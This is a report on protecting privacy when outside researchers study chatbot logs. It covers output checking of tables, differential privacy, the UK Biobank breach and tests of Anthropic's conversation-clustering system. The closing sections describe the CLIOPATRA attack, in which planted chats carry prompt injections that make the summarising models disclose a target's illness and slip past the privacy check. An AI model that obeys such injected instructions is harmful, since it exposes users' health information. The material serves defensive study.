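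Dummy tables don't have to be very realistic. Code processes an invented 71-year-old patient in the same way as a real one, and correct code will count the real patients correctly even if none of them resembles her.

In a study of conversations, the hard step is judging what people mean, so the practice data must closely resemble real messages. Otherwise, a classifier that handles the practice data perfectly may still misread real users. For example, an invented user might ask, "Can I take two 5 mg tablets today if I missed yesterday's?", while a real user might write "forgot the white one yday can i do 2" after forty messages about something else, half of them in Tagalog.

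A developer could have a model write thousands of dummy conversations, but they would probably be tidier than real ones. If the same model then labelled them, its accuracy would likely look better than it is, because the harmful replies would be the kind it already detects. Training the model on real logs first would make the conversations more realistic, but the model might then copy real users' details into them.

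It is probably best to use different data at each stage. Invented conversations are enough to check that the code runs. Public chats are better for testing questions, although some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories when Anthropic's partners ran them on real Claude traffic. For the final test, approved readers should label a sample from the real log inside the environment. If they label 400 conversations and the model's labels match theirs on 90%, the margin of error on that figure is about three percentage points. Failures that occur in one conversation in 10,000 will need a separate test on conversations the model has flagged.

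Real conversations can also leak through the code. OpenSAFELY can safely publish its researchers' code because they write it without seeing any patient records. A researcher who has read real chats may paste one into her instructions to the model as an example, so someone has to check the instructions before she publishes them. Error messages need checking too, since a program that fails on an unusual chat message may print it.

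### Recording every query

OpenSAFELY's public log also shows what each action in a job does. Researchers who abandon a project must still publish their code within 12 months of running any of it on real records.

A similar record for chat logs should include the exact wording of each question, the model that answered it, the sample and every result that left the environment. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a researcher had tried 20 versions of a question and reported only the most striking answer. Output checkers also need the earlier results, because they can't prevent differencing without knowing what is already public.

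Publishing the record immediately could ruin some studies, because scammers could see which phrases researchers were searching for and stop using them. Anthropic discloses a study's sampling period only afterwards, partly so that nobody can plant conversations in it. Publishing the queries after a fixed delay would give similar protection. An outside body should also hold a copy of the record, particularly of questions the developer refused, since the developer has little reason to publicise them.

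An audit log is useful only if someone reads it and has the power to act on it. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that secure research environments must link audit logs to institutional accountability for what happens to data after approval, and uses the UK Biobank breach as the main example.

### How records left UK Biobank's platform

The records offered for sale in April 2026 seem to have left UK Biobank's platform through a gap in its download controls. In August 2024 UK Biobank finished marking all the data files it supplied as non-downloadable. Researchers needed their results for publication, so they could still download files they had made themselves, and there was no output check on those files. UK Biobank believes the people behind the three sale listings altered participants' records and then exported them this way.

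UK Biobank already knew about this gap. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government that family doctors' records would stay off the platform until it had an output check. In March 2026, the month before the listings came to light, the health-privacy campaign group medConfidential warned in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform was operating "seemingly without output checking".

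Early accounts of the breach were partly wrong. In two of the three cases, the exporter was using someone else's account, but *UK Biobank Data* (2026), Parallel Parliament's record of a House of Lords debate, quotes a minister who had called the breach "a legitimate download" by an accredited organisation. UK Biobank says that the exported data were tables and that researchers have never been able to download whole genomes, but The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* reported that the data included genome sequences.

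Monitoring didn't catch the exports either. The company that runs the platform looked for suspicious downloads only after they had happened, and UK Biobank's own internet searches did not find the listings. UK Biobank learned of them from an anonymous email on 14 April. It later obtained archived activity logs going back to mid-2024, but warned that they might be incomplete.

One precaution that did work was giving each project its own participant codes, which let UK Biobank trace even a screenshot of a few rows to the project that had received them. In one case, the screenshot in the listing matched a project at a Beijing hospital, but the dataset itself matched a project in Shanghai, and UK Biobank had no explanation for the mismatch in June.

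Data can leak through researchers and their institutions as well as through the platform. Before August 2024, UK Biobank let about 1,500 institutions download data, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. Despite compulsory training, researchers have accidentally posted records online along with their analysis code. UK Biobank now scans for such files every day, and it suspended a major US university over one researcher's carelessness.

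After the breach, UK Biobank had to email 28,582 researchers to tell them the platform was closed. Six months later, an outside security firm had confirmed that the platform met the requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for permission from the government and health-data bodies to reopen it, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

Better identity checks would have made the exports harder, but a registered researcher could still have made them. The decisive failure was the missing output check. In OpenSAFELY, someone with a borrowed account would still have to get any file past the two checkers. OpenSAFELY's Airlock also restricts very large files automatically, which might well have stopped a table covering 500,000 people. A size limit would protect an AI developer less, because a single copied conversation can be smaller than an ordinary table of results.

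## Checking counts and tables before release

UK Biobank had nobody to check each file and decide whether it could be released. For tables of counts, a checker can follow long-established rules. Most of these rules also apply to chat logs, provided the checker verifies whether each number is a count of conversations or of people.

Suppose a researcher has used a model to label a sample of chatbot conversations from three countries. She wants to take out this table of the conversations it flagged as harmful (the numbers are invented):

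| Harm | Portugal | Ireland | Malta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose without a warning | 212 | 148 | 23 | 383 |
| False voting information | 64 | 41 | 12 | 117 |
| Encouragement to self-harm | 31 | 18 | 4 | 53 |
| Help with a scam | 87 | 126 | 16 | 229 |
| Total | 394 | 333 | 55 | 782 |

### Small counts and the totals that expose them

The checker first applies the threshold rule. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* sets the minimum at 10 people for every table, chart and piece of text. One cell fails because it shows only four cases of encouragement to self-harm in Malta. Malta has only about half a million people, and someone who knows that a friend had a frightening exchange with this chatbot might guess that she is one of the four.

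The lowest defensible minimum is three contributors per published figure. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of an industry with two companies and a published turnover of £1,000,000. A company that knows its own turnover was £400,000 can work out that its rival's was £600,000. If the total includes a third company, it can't tell how the remainder is split between the other two. Most organisations set the minimum at 5 or 10 to leave a margin for error, according to *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023). Flowminder's minimum of 15 for phone records serves the same purpose.

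UK LLC also withholds zeros, because a zero, like a figure of 100%, can reveal something about everyone in a group. If a clinic trialled a chatbot with 30 patients and a table showed that all 30 had discussed suicide with it, anyone who knew that a neighbour was in the trial would learn that the neighbour had discussed suicide. Some zeros are harmless because no other number was possible. The Honest Broker Service's *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026), the rules for health data in Northern Ireland, give the example of Covid vaccinations in 2018. An equivalent in a chat log would be the number of voice conversations before the voice feature existed.

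The researcher replaces the 4 with a dash, but a reader can recover it by subtracting the other figures from the total, either in the self-harm row (53 − 31 − 18 = 4) or in the Malta column (55 − 23 − 12 − 16 = 4). She therefore has to hide three more cells, such as Ireland's 18 in the same row, Malta's 12 in the same column, and Ireland's 41 in the same row as the 12. If she left the 41 visible, a reader could recover the 18 from Ireland's column and then the 4 from the self-harm row. With all four cells hidden, a reader can work out from the totals only that Malta's self-harm count is between 0 and 16.

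She has now hidden three harmless figures to protect one. Statistical offices accept this because they publish the same tables every year and want the totals to agree. Ritchie generally advises against it for research, where tables vary and researchers resent losing harmless results. She could instead leave out the totals or merge two categories. Merging Ireland with Malta would give 22 cases of encouragement to self-harm and keep every total exact, but nobody could study Malta separately. Researchers usually try merging first. Merging also makes them more likely to use the same categories in every table, which leaves fewer figures to subtract from one another.

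### Rounding every count

A third method is to round every published count. OpenSAFELY first hides counts of 7 or less, then rounds the rest, typically to the nearest 5. It used to hide only counts of 5 or less, but its *Updated disclosure control guidance* explains that a published 5 then had to be a 6 or a 7, because the other counts that round to 5 (3, 4 and 5 itself) were already hidden. With the higher threshold, the smallest published figure is 10, which could stand for any count from 8 to 12.

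Rounding works only if the researcher does it before calculating anything else. Suppose she rounds her table but adds that 7.3% of the flagged conversations in Malta involved encouragement to self-harm. Readers can then work out the hidden count, because 7.3% of 55 is 4.

### When one user makes up most of a count

The checker finds that Ireland's 126 conversations about scams came from 14 accounts, which passes the threshold of 10. But one account had 90 of the conversations, a second had 24, and the other 12 had one each, so the total mostly reflects one person's use. Statisticians call this problem dominance and have two common tests for it.

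The N-K rule limits how much of a cell's total can come from its largest contributions. With the usual settings, the top two must account for less than 90%. Here they account for 114 of 126, or 90.5%, so the cell fails.

The p% rule limits how closely the second-largest contributor to a cell can estimate the largest contribution. The second-heaviest user knows she had 24 conversations, so she can subtract them from the total of 126 and conclude that the heaviest user had at most 102. That is 13% above the true figure of 90. The usual minimum gap is 10%, so the cell passes.

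Ritchie thinks checkers shouldn't spend much time on dominance without a good reason, because an attacker would have to know a lot about the other contributors and the problem arises only when a few values are far larger than the rest. That is probably fair for patient records, but chat logs are more likely to have this problem because one person or program can easily hold a hundred times as many conversations as another.

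The simplest solution is to count each account once, which changes Ireland's 126 to 14. Every other flagged conversation in the table came from a different account, so only this cell and its totals change. After rounding to the nearest 5 and hiding the one count below 10, the researcher can release this table:

| Harm | Portugal | Ireland | Malta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose without a warning | 210 | 150 | 25 | 385 |
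| False voting information | 65 | 40 | 10 | 115 |
| Encouragement to self-harm | 30 | 20 | – | 55 |
| Help with a scam | 85 | 15 | 15 | 115 |
| Total | 395 | 220 | 55 | 670 |

Subtraction now suggests that the hidden figure is 5, but the rounded figures are consistent with any whole number from 0 to 9, a range readers could already infer from the dash. The table therefore needs only one dash instead of four. But some columns no longer add up (Portugal's comes to 390 rather than 395), so the researcher should add a note about the rounding.

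The correction also improves the research. The first table made scams look like Ireland's second most common harm, but most of those conversations came from one account. If she cares about the amount of scam activity as well as the number of people involved, she could report separately that a few accounts produced most of it.

### Two releases that differ by one person

A table that is safe by itself can reveal something when compared with another. Suppose the researcher publishes exact figures showing that, in conversations up to 30 April, the chatbot told 23 people in Malta a drug dose without a warning, and that 11 of them had asked about methadone. She then extends the study by a day and publishes 24 and 12. A reader can subtract the first figures from the second and learn that one person was added on 1 May and had asked about methadone. Someone whose flatmate mentioned using the chatbot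 that evening might conclude that the flatmate was that person.

If she rounds all four figures, both releases show 25 and 10, and readers can't detect the extra person. Rounding doesn't always hide a change this well. An increase from 12 to 13 would appear as a jump from 10 to 15, so a reader would know that the number rose by somewhere between one and nine.

OpenSAFELY originally asked for rounding only when a checker saw a risk of this kind. As projects multiplied, checkers found it harder to keep track of overlapping results, so OpenSAFELY now recommends rounding every count. Checking every possible combination of results is impossible even in principle because, as Green, Ritchie and Smith (2020) point out in *Understanding output checking*, a study for Eurostat, a new table could be combined with any past or future one. With 1,000 earlier results on file, a computer would have to compare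 each new table with 1,000 single results, about 500,000 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

Ritchie found very little evidence on how often differencing causes harm in research environments. He thinks the danger is mostly confined to results from the same project, because different researchers rarely define their groups in the same way. An AI developer can further reduce the risk between projects by drawing a new sample for each one, as Anthropic does.

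Within one study, however, every table describes the same conversations, and a reader can sometimes work out a withheld figure from the released ones. In an example from Anthropic, a model rates the user's frustration as low, medium or high in each conversation in a cluster of 100. The system releases the figures for low (70%) and medium (29%) but withholds the third because the category is too small. The remaining 1% must be one conversation with high frustration.

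UK LLC would refuse this release, because a hidden count that readers can work out is one of its most common reasons for rejecting a file. Anthropic regards a recovered count as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, a small group or an organisation. Anthropic is right in this example, because nobody can identify one frustrated user among 100 strangers. But the same subtraction could expose someone if the cluster described people at one small company and the categories were stages of an illness.

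### Hard rules and rules of thumb

Checkers can apply thresholds in two ways. Under a rules-based system, a count below the threshold always fails. Under a principles-based system, the threshold is a rule of thumb, and a researcher can ask for an exception if the result identifies nobody and matters to her work, and if she rarely makes such requests.

For example, a researcher may find that the chatbot encouraged self-harm in four of 250,000 conversations sampled from around the world. A strict minimum count of 10 would block that finding. A checker with discretion would ask how someone could use it to identify a user. A reader would already have to know that a particular user had such a conversation and that it was in the sample, and would then learn almost nothing new. The checker could reasonably approve the finding.

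Checkers can also use their discretion to be stricter. A checker might require any result about self-harm in a small country to cover at least 30 people instead of 10. National Records of Scotland has a higher threshold for results from its more sensitive data, according to Ritchie.

Most European research data centres already described themselves as principles-based in 2020, with France as an exception, according to Green and colleagues' study for Eurostat. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) recommends this approach to new services. Researchers need training for it because they have to justify any exception. Many organisations that claim to have hard rules occasionally relax them, which Ritchie says can combine inefficiency with uncertainty.

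Hard rules let outsiders tell whether the checker followed them, which matters more at an AI company than in a health service. If a developer's employee may approve one count of 6 and refuse another, the researcher has to trust that what the counts showed didn't influence the decisions. A developer could keep the flexibility and most of the trust by recording the reason for every exception it grants or refuses.

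### What SACRO and acro automate

Ritchie classes about 90% of requests as routine, 9% as needing some judgement and 1% as unlike any seen before. SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs), a British project led by the University of the West of England, built free software for the routine requests. Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022) describe how it works in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*.

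The main component is a package called acro, which works with the statistical languages Python, R and Stata. A researcher who would normally make a table in Python with the command "crosstab" types "acro.crosstab" instead. The package produces the same table and also checks every cell. By default it looks for cells with fewer than 10 contributors, cells whose two largest contributors account for 90% or more of the total, and cells with a p% ratio below 10%. The data holder can change these settings in a short text file.

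The researcher sees immediately which cells failed and why. She can have the software hide them, redesign the table, or request an exception with a reason. When she finishes, the software writes a report. A human checker opens the report in a separate viewer that highlights the failed cells in red, and the checker approves or rejects each result. The viewer leaves rejected results out of the release package. The checker also reviews results marked "pass", because the label means only that they met the minimum checks.

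The software doesn't compare tables, so it would miss both the methadone example and any hidden figure that readers could recover from an earlier release. It also can't check whether a count refers to separate people, a question Ritchie lists for human checkers but not for software. In a chat log with one row per conversation, ten conversations from a single user would pass the threshold. For the check to protect people, the developer would have to supply a table with one row per account.

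The evidence that SACRO works well is encouraging but limited. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, the project's final report by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, describes a trial at the Grampian Data Safe Haven in Scotland. Staff there ran the software on files from old projects, compared the results with the original human decisions, and concluded that it "met the accuracy of a human output checker". The report doesn't give the number of files tested or the number of errors made by the software or the human checkers, and Grampian was a partner in the project. Software that matched the human decisions would also repeat any mistakes in them.

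Preen and colleagues report that automated tests cover more than 99% of the Python code. This shows that the program does what its developers intended, but not how many disclosive tables it catches.

In *Testing SACRO in the wild*, Green describes practical problems that users have since found. The software failed for some people with older versions of their statistical programs. It also couldn't interpret a Stata command that creates variables and fits a model at once, so users had to do this in two steps. The team was still surveying researchers about turnaround times and had no measured time savings to report. Organisations deploying the software include Public Health Scotland and the SAIL Databank in Wales.

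### How long checking takes and what goes wrong

The best figures on checking time come from *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023), by the Bennett Institute, the Oxford team that built OpenSAFELY. The paper covers 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022. A typical request contained five files, and checkers answered 91% of requests within seven days. Reviewers also recorded their time for 75 of the requests. About 55% of those reviews took less than 10 minutes, and about 95% took less than 30.

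By the end of that period the service was receiving more than 40 requests a month. If two people each spend 15 minutes on every request, that is about 20 hours of work a month. This is a small workload for an AI developer running a few dozen studies, but it grows when thousands of researchers submit files. UK Biobank estimated that it would need 80 staff.

Other services are slower. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2023 that checking could take more than ten days at busier environments, and the Honest Broker Service allows up to 20 working days for final results. If their reviews take as long as OpenSAFELY's, most of this time must be waiting, so hiring another checker might shorten the delay more than new software would.

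OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* breaks down the reasons for rejection:

| Problem | Approximate share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Counts that the researcher had not rounded | 30% |
| Too little explanation of what the file shows | 25% |
| Low counts that she had not hidden properly | 20% |
| No underlying data for the checker to examine | 10% |
| A type of file that the service does not accept | 10% |

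About half of the rejections therefore involve rounding or hiding numbers, which software can do. Much of the rest comes from poor explanations and missing data. These problems would probably be worse for chat logs, because a checker who reads "harm type 3: 41" needs to know the instructions the model used to recognise harm type 3.

The figures cover only the mistakes that checkers caught. A data holder could estimate how many mistakes checkers miss by adding test files with known faults to the queue, such as a table whose hidden cell can be calculated from its totals.

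### Why a threshold hides rare harms

Thresholds cause little trouble in most health research, where the groups of interest are usually large, but safety researchers often look for something rare. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in one of every 10,000 conversations and the developer draws a sample of 250,000, about the size of each sample in Anthropic's pilot, the sample would contain 25 cases on average.

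Anthropic's appendix doesn't give its minimum cluster size. If it were 50, this harm would almost certainly stay hidden. The number of cases in a sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 25, so the chance of getting 50 or more is less than one in 100,000.

Doubling the sample to 500,000 would raise the average to 50, but the count would still be below 50 nearly half the time. To have about a 95% chance of reaching 50, the developer needs an average of about 63 cases, which requires about 630,000 conversations. If the harm were ten times rarer, the developer would need 6.3 million.

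Raising the minimum number of users makes the harm harder to see. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum substantially because the red-teamers it hired to attack its results linked one cluster to a popular open-source tool. With a minimum of 200 users, a developer would need about 2.2 million conversations to have the same 95% chance of seeing the harm.

Even a harm with enough cases may not get its own cluster. The system groups conversations by how a model describes them, so different wording can split one harm across several clusters. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to release, so a rare harm could end up inside a broader description. Anthropic's guidance therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is and open-ended clusters to see what each category contains.

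A threshold doesn't ensure that a released count is right, either. With the false alarms described earlier, only 25 of 275 flags are real. The count of 275 would pass a minimum of 50, but the correct count would not.

### Ways to report a rare harm

The simplest remedy is a larger sample. A developer with a billion conversations a month has enough to draw from, but a model has to read every conversation in the sample, so 630,000 cost about two and a half times as much as 250,000. Combining four quarterly samples of 250,000 would also work, giving about 100 cases, as long as the researcher can wait and the chatbot doesn't change much during the year.

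A targeted sample uses fewer resources if the developer already has a classifier for the harm. The developer could search ten million conversations, find up to 1,000 real cases and run the researcher's questions only on the flagged conversations. She would learn much more about how the harm happens. To calculate a rate, she would also need to know how many conversations the developer searched and how many cases the classifier missed. Users would also lose the protection that random sampling gives them.

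The researcher could also use a broader category. Combining 25 cases of encouragement to self-harm with 40 of encouragement to dangerous dieting gives 65, which passes the check. But if the self-harm cases later double to 50 while the dieting cases fall to 15, the total stays at 65 and readers can't see either change.

A developer can publish useful information without releasing an exact count. If it reports "fewer than 50 in 250,000", readers know that the model flagged fewer than 2 in every 10,000 conversations. Readers can't tell whether a harm was rare or nobody looked for it if the developer drops the category entirely, so the table should include every predefined harm and mark where a count is too low to release.

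A confidential channel could give exact small counts to people outside the company, such as a regulator or a second research team that has signed a confidentiality agreement. These recipients could see that 5 cases in one quarter had become 40 in the next, long before the published count passed 50. The channel helps only if they may raise an alarm without the developer's permission.

A minimum of 50 may also be stricter than necessary for a bare number. A worldwide count of 25 conversations gives hardly any of the identifying details that a written description of them could contain. Counts in predefined categories could reasonably have a lower minimum than written summaries.

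### Adding noise with differential privacy

A developer can publish every count with a random error added, instead of hiding small counts. Differential privacy sets the size of the error so that removing any one person's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 1, this limit is about 2.7. When ε is 0.04, it is about 1.04, a much stronger guarantee.

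To add noise to a count, the developer first works out the sensitivity, which is the most that one person can change the count. If each account counts once, the sensitivity is 1. The developer then adds a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale is the sensitivity divided by epsilon, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale. With a sensitivity of 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4 when epsilon is 1 and about 35 when epsilon is 0.04.

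| True count | Epsilon | Standard deviation of the noise | Range of 95% of published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 1.4 | 22 to 28 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 35 | −50 to 100 |
| 25,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 24,997 to 25,003 |
| 25,000 | 0.04 | 35 | 24,925 to 25,075 |

The noise is the same size whether the true count is large or small, so it hardly affects a count of 25,000 even under the stronger guarantee. With a true count of 25 and an epsilon of 0.04, the published figure is useless and has about an 18% chance of being negative. Ritchie lists absurd results for rare events among the method's drawbacks.

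At an epsilon of 1, though, adding noise is better for the rare-harm researcher than a threshold of 50, because she gets a figure close to 25 instead of nothing. Her sample already has a random error of about 5 in either direction, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 raises this only to about 5.2. The noise also protects against differencing. If two releases have true counts of 23 and 24, the difference between the published figures has a standard deviation of 2, so a reader can't tell whether anyone was added.

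The main difficulty is that researchers usually ask more than one question. Each answer about the same people reveals a little more about them, and in the simplest accounting the answers' epsilons add up. If the developer allows a total epsilon of 1 for a study and the researcher wants 25 overlapping counts, splitting it evenly gives each count 1 ÷ 25 = 0.04. She could instead use half of the total on the count that matters most, giving its noise a standard deviation of 2.8, and accept less accurate counts for the rest.

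Heavy users also increase the noise needed for differential privacy. If a researcher counts conversations and one account can contribute up to 90 of them, the sensitivity is 90, and the noise at an epsilon of 1 has a standard deviation of about 127. Counting each account only once reduces the standard deviation to about 1.4.

Ritchie also warns that the choice of epsilon is subjective and that users may not understand it. A developer can call its figures differentially private while using an epsilon so large that the guarantee means very little. Developers should therefore publish the epsilon for each release and the total for the study. OpenAI adds this kind of noise to its Signals figures, which lose almost no accuracy because they are shares of very large numbers of messages. Differential privacy is still a planned feature in acro, so researchers using it today have to rely on hiding and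 rounding.

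## Checking written summaries and testing them for leaks

A minimum group size protects a count because each conversation adds only one to the total, so none stands out. It doesn't protect a written description in the same way, because a whole phrase can come from one conversation. Suppose a cluster of 140 conversations about mistakes at work has a description that ends with "including a dosing error on a children's cancer ward". The cluster would pass a minimum of 10, 50 or 100, even though that phrase is about one pharmacist.

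*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested how easily summaries can leak private details. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted invented details, such as email addresses, phone numbers and unusual phrases, in about 60% of them. Software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each cluster by quoting example messages. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted details leaked, but they appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

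Mehta then withheld all clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and ran a filter over the remaining descriptions, and nothing leaked. The filter probably prevented most of the leaks, because the threshold removed only 20 of the clusters with planted details. If both runs grouped the conversations in the same way, at least 30 of the 50 leaking clusters were large enough to pass the threshold. However, the filter included patterns for the planted details, and Mehta acknowledges that such a filter would miss a description of a person that contains no name or number.

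### One conversation through Anthropic Insights

Anthropic Insights describes groups of conversations without quoting users. One model rewrites each conversation before another describes the group. The steps below follow the system's original paper, by Tamkin and colleagues, and Anthropic's 2026 appendix, but the example conversation is invented.

A hospital pharmacist types, "I'm the only pharmacist on the children's cancer ward at Westmere. Dr Osei wants a report on Tuesday's dosing error. Help me write it without blaming anyone." Weeks later, Anthropic includes this conversation in a sample of 250,000 for an outside study.

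1. **Facets.** A model reads the conversation and answers the researcher's questions about it. For "What task is the user working on?", it has instructions to leave out private information, so it writes: "The user wants help writing an incident report about a medication error in a hospital." If a question is multiple-choice, the system simply counts the answers. Ordinary code handles questions such as how many messages the user sent.
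2. **Clustering.** The system converts each written answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into a chosen number of clusters. It gives each cluster a centre, assigns every answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats this until the clusters settle. The pharmacist's answer joins others about mistakes in healthcare.
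3. **Minimum size.** The system checks that the cluster has enough conversations and enough separate accounts. Hers has 140 conversations from 118 accounts, so it passes.
4. **Description.** A model reads a sample of the answers in the cluster, but not the original conversations. It writes a short title, such as "Write incident reports about healthcare errors", and a two-sentence summary. It also has instructions to leave out private information.
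5. **Privacy check.** Another model rates the description from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 means that it could identify an individual, and 2 that it could identify a specific organisation or small group. A rating of 3 means that it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, as a letter inviting relatives to Springfield, Ohio, would. The system removes descriptions rated 1 or 2. The pharmacist's would probably get a 5.

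Most of these steps rely on a model following an instruction, and an early mistake can get through the later steps. If the first model had written "the only pharmacist on a children's cancer ward", the description could have repeated that phrase, and the final check might have passed it because it contains no name. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic's staff also read every description before release.

Anthropic's safety team needs to find and ban abusers, so it uses the system without the minimum size or the final check and can trace results to individual accounts. Outside researchers receive only the protected results.

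### What the 2024 tests measured

Tamkin and colleagues tested the original system, then called Clio, in 2024. These are their main results:

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private information in the raw conversations | 5,000 conversations | About 10% |
| Private information after the first model's rewriting | The same conversations | About 1.5% |
| Private information in the final descriptions | The same conversations | None |
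| Accuracy of the privacy check | 1,237 descriptions | 98% |
| Accuracy of the first model's summaries | 200 conversations, checked by hand | 96% |
| Ordinary topics sorted correctly | 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages | 94% |
| Harmful or inappropriate topics sorted correctly | 19,488 artificial chats | 84% |

The privacy check produced the first three figures, so they are only as reliable as the check. Its 98% score came from a test on descriptions of real clusters, about half of which had invented private details added, such as names, addresses and financial information. The test therefore shows that the check detects obvious identifiers, but not whether it detects ordinary facts that together could identify someone.

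The accuracy figures for real conversations also apply only to the topic of a conversation, according to Anthropic. It warns that nobody should cite them for questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, which are the questions a safety researcher is most likely to ask.

A description can be wrong as well as revealing. The model that writes the descriptions has instructions to prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic says that, as a result, the model may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and simple agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". A researcher's question can also cause errors. If the researcher asks for the user's attitude to running, the model will find one in every conversation, and might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running.

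Anthropic therefore recommends that every such question allow an answer like "nothing notable". An output checker should check that the question had this option before approving a description of a harm, because a false and alarming statement about a small group can hurt its members even if it identifies nobody.

### The attacker that Anthropic planned for

For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic asked people outside the company to try to identify users from the results. It first wrote a threat model, which sets out what an attacker wants, what they know and what would count as success.

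The attacker resembles the "motivated intruder" described by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The motivated intruder is a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any publicly available resource. Anthropic's attacker also has the most capable AI models. The attacker knows how the system works, what questions the researcher asked, how many conversations Anthropic sampled, which products they came from and how long the sampling period was. The attacker can also search the web, social media, public records and collections of chatbot conversations such as WildChat.

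Anthropic judges each release by three criteria from draft guidelines on anonymisation by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities:

| Criterion | What it requires | How a description of the pharmacist's cluster could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No combination of details is unique to one person | It mentions the only pharmacist on Westmere's children's cancer ward |
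| No linkage | Nobody can match the data to information about the same person elsewhere | It repeats the unusual title of a talk listed on her hospital's website |
| No inference | The data support no specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual | It says that all the pharmacists at one small hospital had reported errors |

### What Imperial College London found

Anthropic gave its threat model and the clusters it was about to publish to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The team had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more. It could not identify any user and found no violation of the threat model.

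The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence. When many people use the same tool, its distinctive wording appears in many of their conversations and can end up in the cluster's description. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm, because it reveals nothing about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. Even so, besides raising the minimum number of users, it plans to make the model repeat less of this wording in its descriptions and to test future releases with Imperial's linking method before publishing them.

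The finding exposed nobody, as Anthropic says, but it shows that recognisable details from conversations can survive both the automated steps and the staff review. These details were common to many users, and Imperial's work doesn't show how often a detail from a single user's conversation would survive.

The team identified no one, which is fairly good evidence that a skilled stranger would struggle to identify users from this particular release. It is weaker evidence about people who know the user, because Anthropic's attacker has only information that a member of the public could reasonably obtain, while the pharmacist's manager knows about the dosing error and who had to report it. The test also covered only finished clusters, so the team could not influence what went into them.

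### CLIOPATRA: an attack with planted chats

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tests an attack in which someone adds conversations to the log. The attacker knows a few facts about a particular person and wants to learn which illness that person discussed with a chatbot. The attacker writes chats that resemble the target's, hoping that the system will put them all in one cluster. The planted chats count towards the minimum cluster size, so the cluster can pass even if it contains only one real user. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions (prompt injection) meant to make the models that process them reveal the illness in the cluster's description.

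Annamalai and colleagues did not attack Anthropic's live system or any real user. They built a local copy and tried to extract the illness from 100 artificial medical chats, one at a time. In the main experiment, each was mixed with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases. The attacker named a disease only if the published descriptions revealed one:

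| Models used in the local copy | Targets for whom the attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% therefore comes from Qwen models, which the system's instructions weren't designed for. But 17% is still serious, because the attacker can be almost certain of every answer. A model that guessed each disease from the known facts alone was right for 22% of the targets, but an attacker relying on it couldn't tell which guesses were right.

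The attack worked less often on larger samples, where the planted chats were less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target's chat. With the Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it extracted the disease for 26% of targets in samples of 1,000 conversations, 8% in samples of 10,000 and 2% in samples of 100,000. Each sample in Anthropic's pilot contained about 250,000 conversations.

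Across the four model families, 163 descriptions revealed the target's disease, and the system's privacy check flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top rating. Using a stronger model as the checker made no difference.

A description of a 47-year-old man with lung cancer could apply to thousands of people, so it should pass on the system's own scale. The attacker learns something from it only because they know that every other chat in the cluster is fake. The checking model receives only the description, so it can't take this into account. A better model would have the same problem unless it also received information about where the conversations came from.

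Human reviewers might notice a strange description, so Annamalai and colleagues also tried to make the descriptions look harmless. With the Claude models, this version worked for 25% of targets, almost as many as the original. The researchers measured how often the descriptions still contained the target's age, gender or symptoms, and with Claude this was about 15% of the time. They did not test the descriptions on human reviewers.

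The experiments made the attack easier in some ways. The target's chat was always in the sample, and it stated the person's age, gender, symptoms and disease together. The Claude version used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, for the first rewriting step. Haiku was instructed to remove private information but left the disease in 49 of its 100 answers. A newer model might do much better, but Annamalai and colleagues doubt that better filtering alone will be enough.

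### The dispute over planted chats

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk but questioned whether anyone could carry out the attack. In its 2026 appendix, Anthropic calls planting chats possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". An attacker wouldn't know the sampling period in advance or what question the researcher was asking. The planted chats would also have to survive random sampling, end up in the right cluster and get past the automated and human checks.

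Annamalai and colleagues reply that opening the system to outside researchers gives more people the knowledge and the motive to attack it. A researcher, or someone the researcher talks to, may know the questions in advance. Annamalai and colleagues say that the system's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert many conversations, potentially millions, and cite Anthropic's own reporting on misuse as evidence that malicious actors do this routinely.

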